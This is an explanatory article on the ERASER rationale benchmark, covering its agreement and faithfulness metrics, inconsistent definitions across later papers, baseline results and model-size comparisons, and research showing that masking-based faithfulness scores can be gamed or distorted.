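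The method takes little compute because it needs only two extra predictions per text. By contrast, one of the measures that Jain and Wallace used removes each token in turn, which would take over 4,700 predictions for an average Evidence Inference article. A drawback is that *k* is the same for every text in a dataset. A short film review and a very long one both get a 70-token rationale, which might be most of the short review.

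DeYoung and colleagues also calculate the scores at several lengths and average them. They call this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and credit the idea to earlier work on images that removed regions in order of importance and tracked the change in a model's output. For text, they use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Percentages make the results easier to compare between datasets with very different text lengths. For comprehensiveness, the formula is

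AOPC = (1 / (*B* + 1)) × the sum, for *k* from 0 to *B*, of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*ₖ)]

where *B* is 5, the number of lengths, and *r*ₖ contains the highest-scoring tokens up to the *k*th length. The sum has six terms, because it starts at *k* = 0, where nothing has been removed yet. Suppose the original probability is 0.90:

| Tokens removed | Probability afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
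| Top 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Top 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Top 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Top 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The falls add up to 1.37, and dividing by 6 gives an AOPC of 0.228. The ferret code leaves out the zero-removal term and takes a plain mean over the lengths, so it would give 1.37/5, or 0.274. With five lengths, the ferret result is always 20% higher. This does not affect the ranking of methods within a study, but a ferret score could look like an improvement over one calculated from the published formula.

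DeYoung and colleagues write that AOPC works analogously for sufficiency. The extra term matters more here. If we take them literally, the term for *k* = 0 keeps none of the text, so the fall is the prediction for the full text minus the prediction for an empty one. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full text and 0.55, 0.62, 0.75, 0.86 and 0.89 when it reads only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The falls add up to 0.83, for a mean of 0.166. If the model gives an empty text a probability of 0.30, including that fall of 0.60 raises the AOPC to 0.238. That fall depends on the classifier, not on the attribution method.

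Three of the five lengths are 10% of the text or less, so AOPC favors methods that rank the decisive tokens first. In short texts, some lengths can come to the same number of tokens. One percent of a 16-token e-SNLI sentence is 0.16 tokens and 5% is 0.8, so rounding up would remove one token in both cases and rounding down would remove none. The ferret code skips a length that selects the same tokens as the previous one, so it may average over fewer lengths for short texts than for long ones.

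These scores need a chance level as well. DeYoung and colleagues again used random orders and averaged over 10 runs:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness of a random order (higher is better) | Sufficiency of a random order (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.029 | 0.081 |
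| CoS-E | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.081 | 0.487 |

A sufficiency of 0.40 would be better than that of a random order on e-SNLI but worse on the film reviews. On Evidence Inference, a score of 0 is slightly worse than chance, even though it looks perfect. The chance levels for AUPRC come mainly from the human marks, but those for sufficiency also depend on the classifier, so a study that uses a different model has to measure them again.

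### Why hard-selection models get no faithfulness score

DeYoung and colleagues report comprehensiveness and sufficiency only for soft scoring, since they regard hard selection as faithful by construction. Sufficiency would also be uninformative for a hard-selection model. The predicting module receives only the rationale, so its probability is the same for the full input and for the rationale alone. The model would therefore get a perfect score of 0 even if its selecting module picked words at random.

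As a result, we cannot use ERASER's metrics to determine whether hard selection or soft scoring is more faithful. The agreement results are also hard to compare, because DeYoung and colleagues report IOU F1 and token F1 for hard selection but AUPRC for soft scoring. Classification performance is the only measure they report for both.

### The same names with other definitions

Some later work uses ERASER's metrics unchanged. *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of hate speech with human rationales, adopted IOU F1, token F1, AUPRC and both faithfulness formulas. Other papers and toolkits have kept the names but changed the definitions, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable.

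IOU is a common example. The ferret paper lists IOU among ERASER's plausibility measures, but its code reports the plain ratio for the whole text, without the 0.5 threshold or the F1 step. For the ten-token text, the model that marked tokens 6 to 9 gets 0.29 instead of 0. The difference is largest for the model that skipped token 5. Its IOU F1 is 0 because neither of its spans is long enough, but ferret gives it 0.8 because the plain ratio doesn't split the rationale into spans. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, also describes ERASER's IOU as the plain ratio.

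Sufficiency has changed direction in several papers. Shanklin and colleagues reverse the signs of metrics where lower is better, so that a larger number always means a more faithful rationale in their framework. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, who studied a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases, use a version from Carton and colleagues:

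reversed sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*))

Higher scores are now better, and the "max" sets negative differences to 0, which changes averages. If ERASER's sufficiency is 0.30 for one text and −0.20 for another, the mean is 0.05, which would give a reversed score of 0.95. Setting the negative value to 0 raises the mean to 0.15 and lowers the reversed score to 0.85.

Namazov and colleagues also normalize the scores. A classifier gives some probability to each class even when all the text is masked, and this limits how far its prediction can fall. If a classifier gives "negative" 0.90 for a full review and 0.85 for a blank one, almost any rationale will have a sufficiency close to 0. To correct for this, let *S* be the reversed sufficiency of the rationale, and *S*₀ the reversed sufficiency of a fully masked text. Then

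normalized sufficiency = (*S* − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀)

normalized comprehensiveness = max(0, *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)) / (1 − *S*₀)

A rationale that is no better than a blank text now gets a sufficiency of 0, and one that fully preserves the prediction gets 1. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.90 for the full review, 0.50 without the rationale and 0.86 with the rationale alone. If the model gives a blank text 0.30, the different definitions produce these scores for the same rationale:

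| Definition | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues | 0.04 | Lower |
| Sufficiency with its sign reversed, Shanklin and colleagues | −0.04 | Higher |
| Reversed sufficiency, Namazov and colleagues | 0.96 | Higher |
| Normalized sufficiency, Namazov and colleagues | 0.93 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, DeYoung and colleagues | 0.40 | Higher |
| Normalized comprehensiveness, Namazov and colleagues | 0.67 | Higher |

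A sufficiency of 0.9 could therefore describe a very good rationale or a very bad one, and a paper's wording may not make clear which. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) states that a faithful rationale has "high sufficiency". This fits the reversed score and the everyday meaning of the word, but under ERASER's formula a faithful rationale has low sufficiency.

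Toolkits also differ in how they remove text. With ferret, a user can delete tokens or replace them with a mask token, and a classifier may react differently to the two. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both metrics, which randomly set to zero some of the numbers that represent each token inside the model, instead of removing a fixed set of words. If a token has an importance score of 0.8, the soft sufficiency test keeps about 80% of its numbers and the soft comprehensiveness test keeps about 20%. The aim is to avoid giving the classifier broken sentences unlike those in its training data.

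The number of removal steps also varies. The toolkit beexai cites ERASER for its comprehensiveness metric but removes features one at a time instead of in five steps. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) treats sufficiency and comprehensiveness as the same score for different removal orders, so the best possible value of one is the worst possible value of the other. This does not hold for ERASER's five lengths, because comprehensiveness removes at most half of the text and sufficiency removes at least half.

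Finally, *Gender Bias in Explainability* computes its soft metrics from the probability of the correct class, whereas ERASER uses the probability of the predicted class. This matters only when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it gives a negative review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and removing the rationale lowers this to 0.50. ERASER's comprehensiveness score is 0.40. With only two classes, the probability of the correct class rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so a score based on that class would be −0.40.

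## What did the original experiments find, and did they test model size?

DeYoung and colleagues did not test model size. Their paper never compares a small and a large version of the same model, or reports that small models match large ones. It gives results for several baselines, simple systems that later researchers can try to beat. Two of these differ enormously in size, but also in other ways that affect how well they find evidence.

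DeYoung and colleagues changed many scores between the 2019 preprint and the final paper, and added LIME. For the two systems that differ in size, most of the changes were small, but one reversed which system scored higher.

### The baselines

One baseline is the hard-selection model of Lei and colleagues. DeYoung and colleagues built its selecting and predicting modules from BERT, a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of unlabeled text, with a small recurrent network on top. They trained an unsupervised version on the correct labels alone, as in the original work, and a supervised version that also learned to select the tokens that people had marked.

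The unsupervised version is hard to train. Each word is either kept or dropped, so ordinary training, which relies on small changes in a network's output, cannot improve the selection directly. Lei and colleagues instead sampled selections from the module's probabilities and made the ones that worked well more likely. But a long text has a huge number of possible selections, and a few samples give little information about the rest. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the ERASER paper, says that this method has high variance and is particularly sensitive to the settings a researcher chooses.

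Another baseline is a pipeline that Lehman and colleagues developed for Evidence Inference. It splits a text into sentences, and one network judges whether each sentence is evidence. A second network then predicts the label from the selected text. Both are gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network. They receive each word as a word vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word in a large collection of text. DeYoung and colleagues used GloVe, a public set of word vectors, for most datasets, and vectors based on medical abstracts for Evidence Inference.

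The pipeline needs human rationales. Its evidence finder learns from sentences that people marked, with randomly chosen sentences as negative examples. The predicting network also trains on human-marked sentences, but at test time it receives the evidence finder's less reliable selections. This was a serious problem in Lehman and colleagues' own tests, where the pipeline's classification F1 was at most 0.417 with GRUs, compared with 0.739 for a neural network that received the human-marked evidence.

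DeYoung and colleagues also built a "BERT-to-BERT" pipeline, which has the same two stages but uses BERT for each.

For soft scoring, a single classifier reads the whole text, and attention, gradients or LIME then score each token. The classifier passes BERT's output to an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, and combines the results using attention weights. BERT can read only 512 tokens at once, so longer texts go through it in pieces, and DeYoung and colleagues hoped the LSTM would learn to compensate for the breaks. For the datasets with the longest texts, they lacked the computing power for this approach and used GloVe vectors instead of BERT.

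### Human rationales improved agreement more than classification

The table gives the preprint's scores for the Lei model.

| Dataset | Training | Classification | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Labels only | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| Movie Reviews | Labels and rationales | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| MultiRC | Labels only | 0.652 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC | Labels and rationales | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
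| CoS-E | Labels only | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | Labels and rationales | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.331 |
| e-SNLI | Labels only | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| e-SNLI | Labels and rationales | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |

Supervision improved IOU F1 on all four datasets and token F1 on three. On the film reviews, token F1 fell slightly, although the highlights formed better phrases. The zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E mean that the unsupervised model selected almost none of the tokens people had marked. DeYoung and colleagues believe its training broke down on these two datasets.

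Classification scores hardly changed, even where agreement with human evidence changed greatly. On MultiRC, token F1 rose from 0 to 0.456, while the classification score rose by 0.003. DeYoung and colleagues remark in the final paper that the agreement gained from supervision does not seem to correlate strongly with predictive performance. They were comparing two ways of training the same model, so this is not evidence about whether a larger model would agree more with people.

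A different design gave similar results on FEVER but not on the film reviews. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) built a model that makes a separate prediction from each sentence of a text and uses the sentence with the most confident prediction as its rationale. On FEVER, adding human rationales to the training raised the F1 of the selected sentences from 79.7% to 91.9%, but classification F1 only rose from 90.1% to 90.7%. On the film reviews, classification F1 rose from 53.3% to 85.6%. Reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so a single sentence can easily point to the wrong label, and human rationales helped the model pick sentences that reflect the overall verdict. Glockner and colleagues quote a negative review that praises the actors for several sentences before concluding that the film "ultimately fails".

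### No design suited every dataset

DeYoung and colleagues say in their announcement of the benchmark that no single model adapted well to both the length of the texts and the granularity of the rationales. In the preprint, the BERT version of the Lei model took too much compute to run on Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER. The pipelines could handle long texts, but they select whole sentences, so they suit CoS-E and e-SNLI poorly, where people often marked only a few words.

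Even on MultiRC, which suited both designs, the better model depended on the metric. In the preprint, the supervised Lei model scores higher on token F1 (0.456 to the BERT pipeline's 0.402), but the pipeline scores higher on IOU F1 (0.419 to 0.271). The pipeline selects whole sentences, as MultiRC's annotators did, while the Lei model can select separate pieces of a marked sentence.

The Lei model also beat the BERT pipeline at classification on the datasets where both ran. DeYoung and colleagues suggest this may simply be because the Lei model can pass more text to its predicting module.

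### Attention agreed with people, but other scores mattered more to the classifier

The film reviews show the clearest contrast between plausibility and faithfulness. In the final results, attention agreed better with the human evidence, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. LIME's score was barely above the 0.259 of a random order. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, so the words it ranked highest had more effect on the classifier's output.

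The preprint compares attention with gradients on all seven datasets:

| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, gradients | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | −0.001 | 0.015 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| FEVER | 0.617 | 0.271 | −0.011 | 0.070 |
| MultiRC | 0.240 | 0.224 | 0.145 | 0.164 |
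| CoS-E | 0.607 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.160 |
| e-SNLI | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.115 | 0.451 |

These comprehensiveness scores use one rationale length per dataset, between 10% and 30% of the text, so they are not directly comparable with the final scores.

In the preprint, gradients were more comprehensive than attention on every dataset, while attention had the higher AUPRC on all but e-SNLI. Gradients had better sufficiency on four datasets and attention on three. In the final paper, attention still often agreed better with people, and LIME and gradients were usually more comprehensive. On FEVER and e-SNLI, however, LIME also had the highest AUPRC, so attention lost the large lead it had on FEVER in the preprint.

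Attention can mislead partly because the classifier applies it to the network's representations of the words, not to the original words. Each representation may contain information from any other word in the text. Jain and colleagues argue that the weights therefore reflect unknown interactions among words, not the importance of individual ones.

On Evidence Inference, attention ranked the human evidence far above chance, but removing the top 20% of an article's tokens, about 950 on average, lowered the probability of the predicted class by only 0.001. The classifier may have made little use of the article. Lehman and colleagues found that a network given only the prompt had a classification F1 of 0.472, because some kinds of treatment are more likely than others to produce significant results. The preprint's classifier was also given the article, but scored 0.428. A classifier that relies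 only on the prompt will score low on comprehensiveness whatever its attention highlights in the article.

### The nearest thing to a comparison of sizes

DeYoung and colleagues used only base-sized BERT models. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, describes a base version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns during training) and a large version with 24 layers and 340 million. Training the same pipeline with each version would have been a reasonable test of size. DeYoung and colleagues discuss larger models as a practical problem because they could not run them on long texts such as those in Evidence Inference.

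The closest they come to a size comparison is between the GRU and BERT pipelines. In Lehman and colleagues' original system, each GRU had 32 hidden units. If it reads word vectors of 200 numbers, a GRU of that size has about 22,000 parameters, or one five-thousandth as many as BERT-base. (This leaves out the vectors themselves, which would add 20 million numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000 words.) These are the two pipelines' token F1 scores:

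| Dataset | GRU, final | BERT, final | GRU, preprint | BERT, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.123 | 0.468 | 0.098 | 0.493 |
| BoolQ | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.116 | 0.143 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| FEVER | 0.523 | 0.812 | 0.554 | 0.796 |
| MultiRC | 0.140 | 0.412 | 0.152 | 0.402 |

BERT scores much higher than the GRU on three datasets and almost the same on BoolQ and the film reviews. Taken alone, those two near ties could suggest that a tiny model finds evidence as well as one thousands of times larger. The film review scores are so close that their order changed between versions of the paper, with the GRU slightly ahead in the preprint and BERT in the final version.

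But these ties probably result more from the pipeline's design than from the models inside it. Glockner and colleagues point out that the BERT pipeline bases its answer on a single sentence, and the same limit presumably applies to the GRU version. A sentence in a film review averages 21 tokens, while the exhaustive marks cover about 150 tokens per review. Even if every token of an average sentence is marked, selecting it gives a token F1 of only about 0.25, or about 0.31 for BoolQ. This leaves little room for either pipeline to outscore the other on these datasets.

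Glockner and colleagues also rescored the BERT pipeline by sentence. They counted a sentence in a film review as evidence if it contained a passage that people had marked, and compared the model's choice with the closest human rationale. Precision was 87.9%, so most of the sentences the pipeline chose contained human-marked evidence. Its sentence-level F1 was 0.717, compared with a token F1 of 0.145. BERT was therefore good at finding evidence in film reviews, though this was mostly not visible in ERASER's token metric. They did not rescore the GRU pipeline, so we don't know whether it would have scored as well.

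BERT clearly leads on datasets where a model can score well by selecting the right sentence. In FEVER, the evidence is a single sentence for 96,702 of the 97,957 training claims. In Evidence Inference, the marked passages average 39 tokens and the sentences about 31, so one sentence often covers most of a passage. Selecting one sentence is less suitable for MultiRC, where the evidence always spans at least two, but BERT's token F1 there is still almost three times the GRU's.

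It would also be wrong to credit these gains to size, since the two pipelines differ in at least three other respects:

- **Pretraining:** BERT had already learned from a large amount of unlabeled text how words relate to one another in context. The GRU's word vectors also came from unlabeled text, but the GRU itself had to learn everything else from the ERASER data.
- **Architecture:** BERT is a Transformer, which lets every word in its input draw on every other word. A GRU passes information along one word at a time.
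- **Training data for the subject:** On Evidence Inference, the BERT pipeline used SciBERT, a version trained on scientific text, while the GRU had only medical word vectors.

DeYoung and colleagues did not test a small Transformer pretrained on the same text as BERT, which might have closed much of the gap, or a GRU with 110 million parameters but no pretraining, which might have closed little of it.

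Agreement can also change by a similar amount when model size stays the same. Glockner and colleagues used BERT-base for all their single-sentence models. On MultiRC, the version trained on labels alone had a sentence-level F1 of 21.4%, while the version that also learned from human rationales had 46.1%. This difference of about 25 points is nearly as large as the gap in token F1 between the GRU and BERT pipelines on the same dataset. Scores for the version without human rationales also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points across three runs that differed only in their random starting values. Comparing a single run of each model could therefore show an apparent effect of size by chance, even if the models were otherwise identical.

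A better test compares models of different sizes that share their architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning method. In April 2020, before the final ERASER paper came out, *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues) reported such a comparison on two ERASER datasets. It used versions of the T5 language model with about 220 million and 11 billion parameters. The larger version had a slightly lower token F1 on the film reviews (0.315 against 0.327) but a higher one on MultiRC (0.769 against 0.699).

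## Can the faithfulness scores be trusted, and compared between models?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how a classifier responds to a text with words missing, and the remaining text is often barely language. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took an excerpt from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", and deleted its words in order of importance. The classifier gave the full excerpt a 0.99 probability of being positive. After "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were deleted, leaving "The and words", the probability was still 0.88. When only "words" was left, it was 0.95.

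The word "words" is not evidence of whether a film is good, so it is unclear what the 0.95 means. The result also depends on how the text is removed. When Crothers and colleagues replaced the same three words with a placeholder for unknown words, the probability fell to 0.72. The same rationale for the same classifier therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.11 with deletion and 0.27 with the placeholder.

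### The objection from unfamiliar text

The basic objection to the faithfulness scores is that classifiers learn from whole texts, so a drop in probability when words are removed may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of evidence.

Carton and colleagues found signs of this with RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and improved pretraining. They trained it on whole texts and then gave it only the words that people had highlighted. Its accuracy on e-SNLI dropped considerably. A version they trained on highlighted words alone did much better, so the highlights contained evidence that the original model could not use in that form. Some of this gain may instead come from e-SNLI's ban on highlighting the premise of neutral pairs, because a model trained on the highlights could learn that an empty premise means "neutral".

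Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They write that, for a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused the probability to fall, because nothing else changed. A model trained on fragments might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

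Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. But the data do not determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on. That response depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers the model started with. They imagine a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "wonderful" is then 0.05. With a different random start, the mask token might get 0.20, and the comprehensiveness would be 0.75, even though the classifier had learned the same thing about "wonderful".

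To see how much this matters, Hase and colleagues trained BERT-base models in the usual way and then trained others on both whole and reduced texts. The reduced texts kept a random 5% to 50% of the tokens and had the same labels as the originals. This cost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets, but it changed comprehensiveness far more. These are the scores for LIME:

| Dataset | Trained on whole texts | Trained on whole and reduced texts |
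|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The largest drop on these datasets was 0.25, on BoolQ, for a search that starts from random selections and keeps the changes that improve the score. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to satisfy, because removals that push the model to an extreme prediction are easier to find. Part of the drop may have another cause. A model trained to label reduced texts learns to use whatever evidence remains, so removing a rationale would affect it less even if unfamiliarity played no role.

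### Raising the score without changing the rationale

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores can change without changing anything a user sees. They added a component that detects the reduced texts used for testing and changes the predictions only for those texts.

On Movie Reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the highlights or the predictions for whole reviews. The new score is close to the maximum, because comprehensiveness cannot exceed the original probability of the predicted class. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, rose from 0.03 to 0.73. On MultiRC, even random highlights rose from 0.10 to 0.75, while LIME scored only 0.31 with the unmodified classifier.

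The modified system responds strongly when words are removed, but the result for random highlights shows that this response has nothing to do with the evidence in those words. Two systems can give the same answers and rationales for every real review, and one can still score five times as high as the other, because the score depends on behavior that users never encounter. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a rationale is faithful, even if the metric correctly measures the system's response to removed words.

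Hsia and colleagues argue that when researchers compete on a good benchmark, honest efforts to improve the score should lead to better technology, and that ERASER's faithfulness metrics fail this test. They do not suggest that anyone has manipulated published results.

### Correct attributions can get unequal scores

Any claim that larger models have more faithful rationales, or less faithful ones, requires a comparison between models. *Normalized AOPC* demonstrates a problem with such comparisons that would remain even if every reduced text were familiar. Take two models that each add up four features:

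Model A = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄

Model B = 0.0*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all four present, both models output 1. We also know exactly how important each feature is, because its weight is its contribution. A perfect attribution method would rank the features by weight, and removing them in that order gives these results:

| Features removed | Fall in Model A | Fall in Model B |
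|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Top three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model B scores higher although both sets of attributions are correct. It relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner as features are removed. Its sufficiency is also better, at 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). ERASER removes at most half of a text for comprehensiveness, but this limit would not eliminate the problem, because removing two of the four features lowers model B's output by 0.9 and the other model's by only 0.7.

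The highest comprehensiveness a model can reach also depends on how it combines features. Suppose one model counts a pair of features if either is present, while another counts the pair only if both are. With the weights used in *Normalized AOPC*, the "either" model cannot score above 0.60 however the features are ranked, while the "both" model can reach 0.925. The earlier review with two damning phrases resembles the "either" model.

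A larger model's comprehensiveness could fall because it draws on more of a text or has learned to recognize the same evidence in several ways. It could also rise because the model relies on fewer words. Neither change would require a change in how faithful the rationales are. One study of encoders, using LIME, found that comprehensiveness rose with model size, but this may not mean that the larger models' rationales were more faithful.

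### Adjusting for each model's limits

The remedy proposed in *Normalized AOPC* is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking of the tokens could get for a given model and text, and to place the actual score between them:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The lower and upper limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for Model A, and 0.35 and 0.90 for Model B. After normalization, correct attributions have a comprehensiveness of 1 for both models. Normalization can also distinguish errors that have the same raw score. Raw comprehensiveness is 0.725 if a method swaps Model A's two least important features, and also if a method ranks Model B's features correctly except that it puts the 0.1 feature first. The normalized scores are 0.90 and 0.68, with the lower score going to the second error because it is more serious.

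The drawback is that finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order of removal, and a text of 12 tokens already has 479 million. A faster version builds up the orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. If it keeps *B* orders for a text of *N* tokens, it needs about *B* × *N*² predictions. Keeping five orders was enough for most datasets. With BERT and a powerful graphics processor, this took about one minute for a text of 100 tokens and 10 minutes for one of 512, BERT's maximum. At that rate, ERASER's 200 test film reviews would take about 33 hours if each were cut to 512 tokens. A dataset of news articles needed 1,000 orders, for reasons that remain unclear. But the limits can be reused for every attribution method tested on the same model and texts.

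*Normalized AOPC* tests whether normalization changes conclusions by comparing rankings before and after it, using twelve models and eight attribution methods. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is completely reversed.

| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
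|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changed the order of models more than the order of methods. A correlation of 0.25 means that more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places. The figures for models are less certain, though, because there were at most twelve models to rank.

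Some models still had much better scores than others after normalization. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. This might reflect a real difference in how well existing methods can explain the two models. But normalization doesn't solve the problem that masked texts are unfamiliar to the models. The limits used to normalize the scores come from predictions on masked texts, so an odd prediction on one of these texts can shift the limits.

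### Equally accurate models react differently to masking

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks. They masked the most important tokens one by one until the predicted class changed, and gave higher scores to models whose predictions changed after less masking. This metric relies on the same kind of altered text as ERASER's faithfulness metrics, though it isn't one of them.

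The largest gap in faithfulness between BERT and RoBERTa was on a dataset of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although they were almost equally good at the task, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. For 86% of the comments, RoBERTa's prediction never changed, however many tokens were masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa is behaving sensibly when it keeps calling such comments harmless. Crothers and colleagues therefore reject an earlier suggestion that RoBERTa's lower scores make it less interpretable than BERT. They prefer to call what the scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against using it to compare models. They also found that masked texts produced internal representations unlike those of the original texts,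 and that the size of the shift differed between BERT and RoBERTa. They suspect that this is why the models react so differently, but they did not test the cause directly.

ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can also favor different models, so reporting only one of them can mislead. Carton and colleagues found this when they scored human rationales on four ERASER datasets (Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI) and two others. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on all six, but on five of them the human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler classifiers. Yet the rationales had better comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, where it was between 0.3 and 0.5, than with the simpler classifiers, where it was much lower.

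Differences in confidence could produce this pattern. If a simple classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 for a full text and 0.50 for an empty one, that probability has little room to fall, so sufficiency will look good and comprehensiveness will look bad. If a classifier starts at 0.99, its probability can fall much further on both tests.

Human rationales often scored poorly even with a single model. The metrics may not be the problem, since a classifier doesn't necessarily use the words people highlight. Some rationales were incomplete. For the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released", an annotator highlighted evidence from a passage about the album but omitted its title, and the rationale alone was almost useless to the classifier. In other cases, the classifier had not learned the task properly. It failed to treat "sits" and "laying" as a contradiction in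 an e-SNLI pair, so a reasonable rationale got a very bad sufficiency score. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the problem lies in the rationale, the classifier or the test.

RoBERTa's accuracy settled after about one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept fluctuating. Two copies of the same model could therefore get different scores just because one was trained for longer.

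### What the proposed repairs solve

Carton and colleagues propose a normalization that needs less computation, the comparison with an empty text that Namazov and colleagues later adopted. It corrects for the distortion that a model's default prediction can cause. On FEVER, human rationales had appeared more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalization removed most of the difference. It does not help with Models A and B, whose scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90 because both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the features are removed. Correcting those scores requires each model's highest and lowest possible scores.

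Neither kind of normalization makes the altered texts more familiar to the classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) address this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by changing how the classifier is trained. In each training batch, they leave half the texts whole and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They tried this with RoBERTa base and large on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on whole texts, although a few training runs on two artificial tasks were unstable. When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class. Classifiers trained with masking did about as well as that guess, which is the best one can expect without any text.

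Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether masked texts still looked unusual inside the model. This is better than assuming that the training worked, but passing the test doesn't prove that an input is familiar to the model. They then measured how much faster accuracy fell when they masked the tokens an attribution method ranked highest than when they masked random ones. On SST-2, the best of the simple methods was masking each token in turn to find its effect, while one gradient method did worse than random.

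Their approach answers the objection that models are scored on unfamiliar text, but only for models trained this way, so it cannot assess a classifier already in use. It also does not solve the problem of Models A and B, since one model may still rely on fewer words than another. It would not stop someone from adding a component that recognizes masked texts, as Hsia and colleagues did. It also depends on a mask token, which most generative language models lack.

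In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) train a separate copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs and run the tests on that copy. An older alternative retrains the model on texts from which each attribution method has removed the important words. But the pattern of gaps can give away the label, so the retrained model may do well by using the gaps rather than the remaining words. Random masking avoids this. To check their metric, Zheng and colleagues made an attribution method worse in steps, so that they knew the correct ranking. Their metric recovered this ranking better than existing metrics did, while a plain removal test sometimes ranked completely random explanations above better ones.

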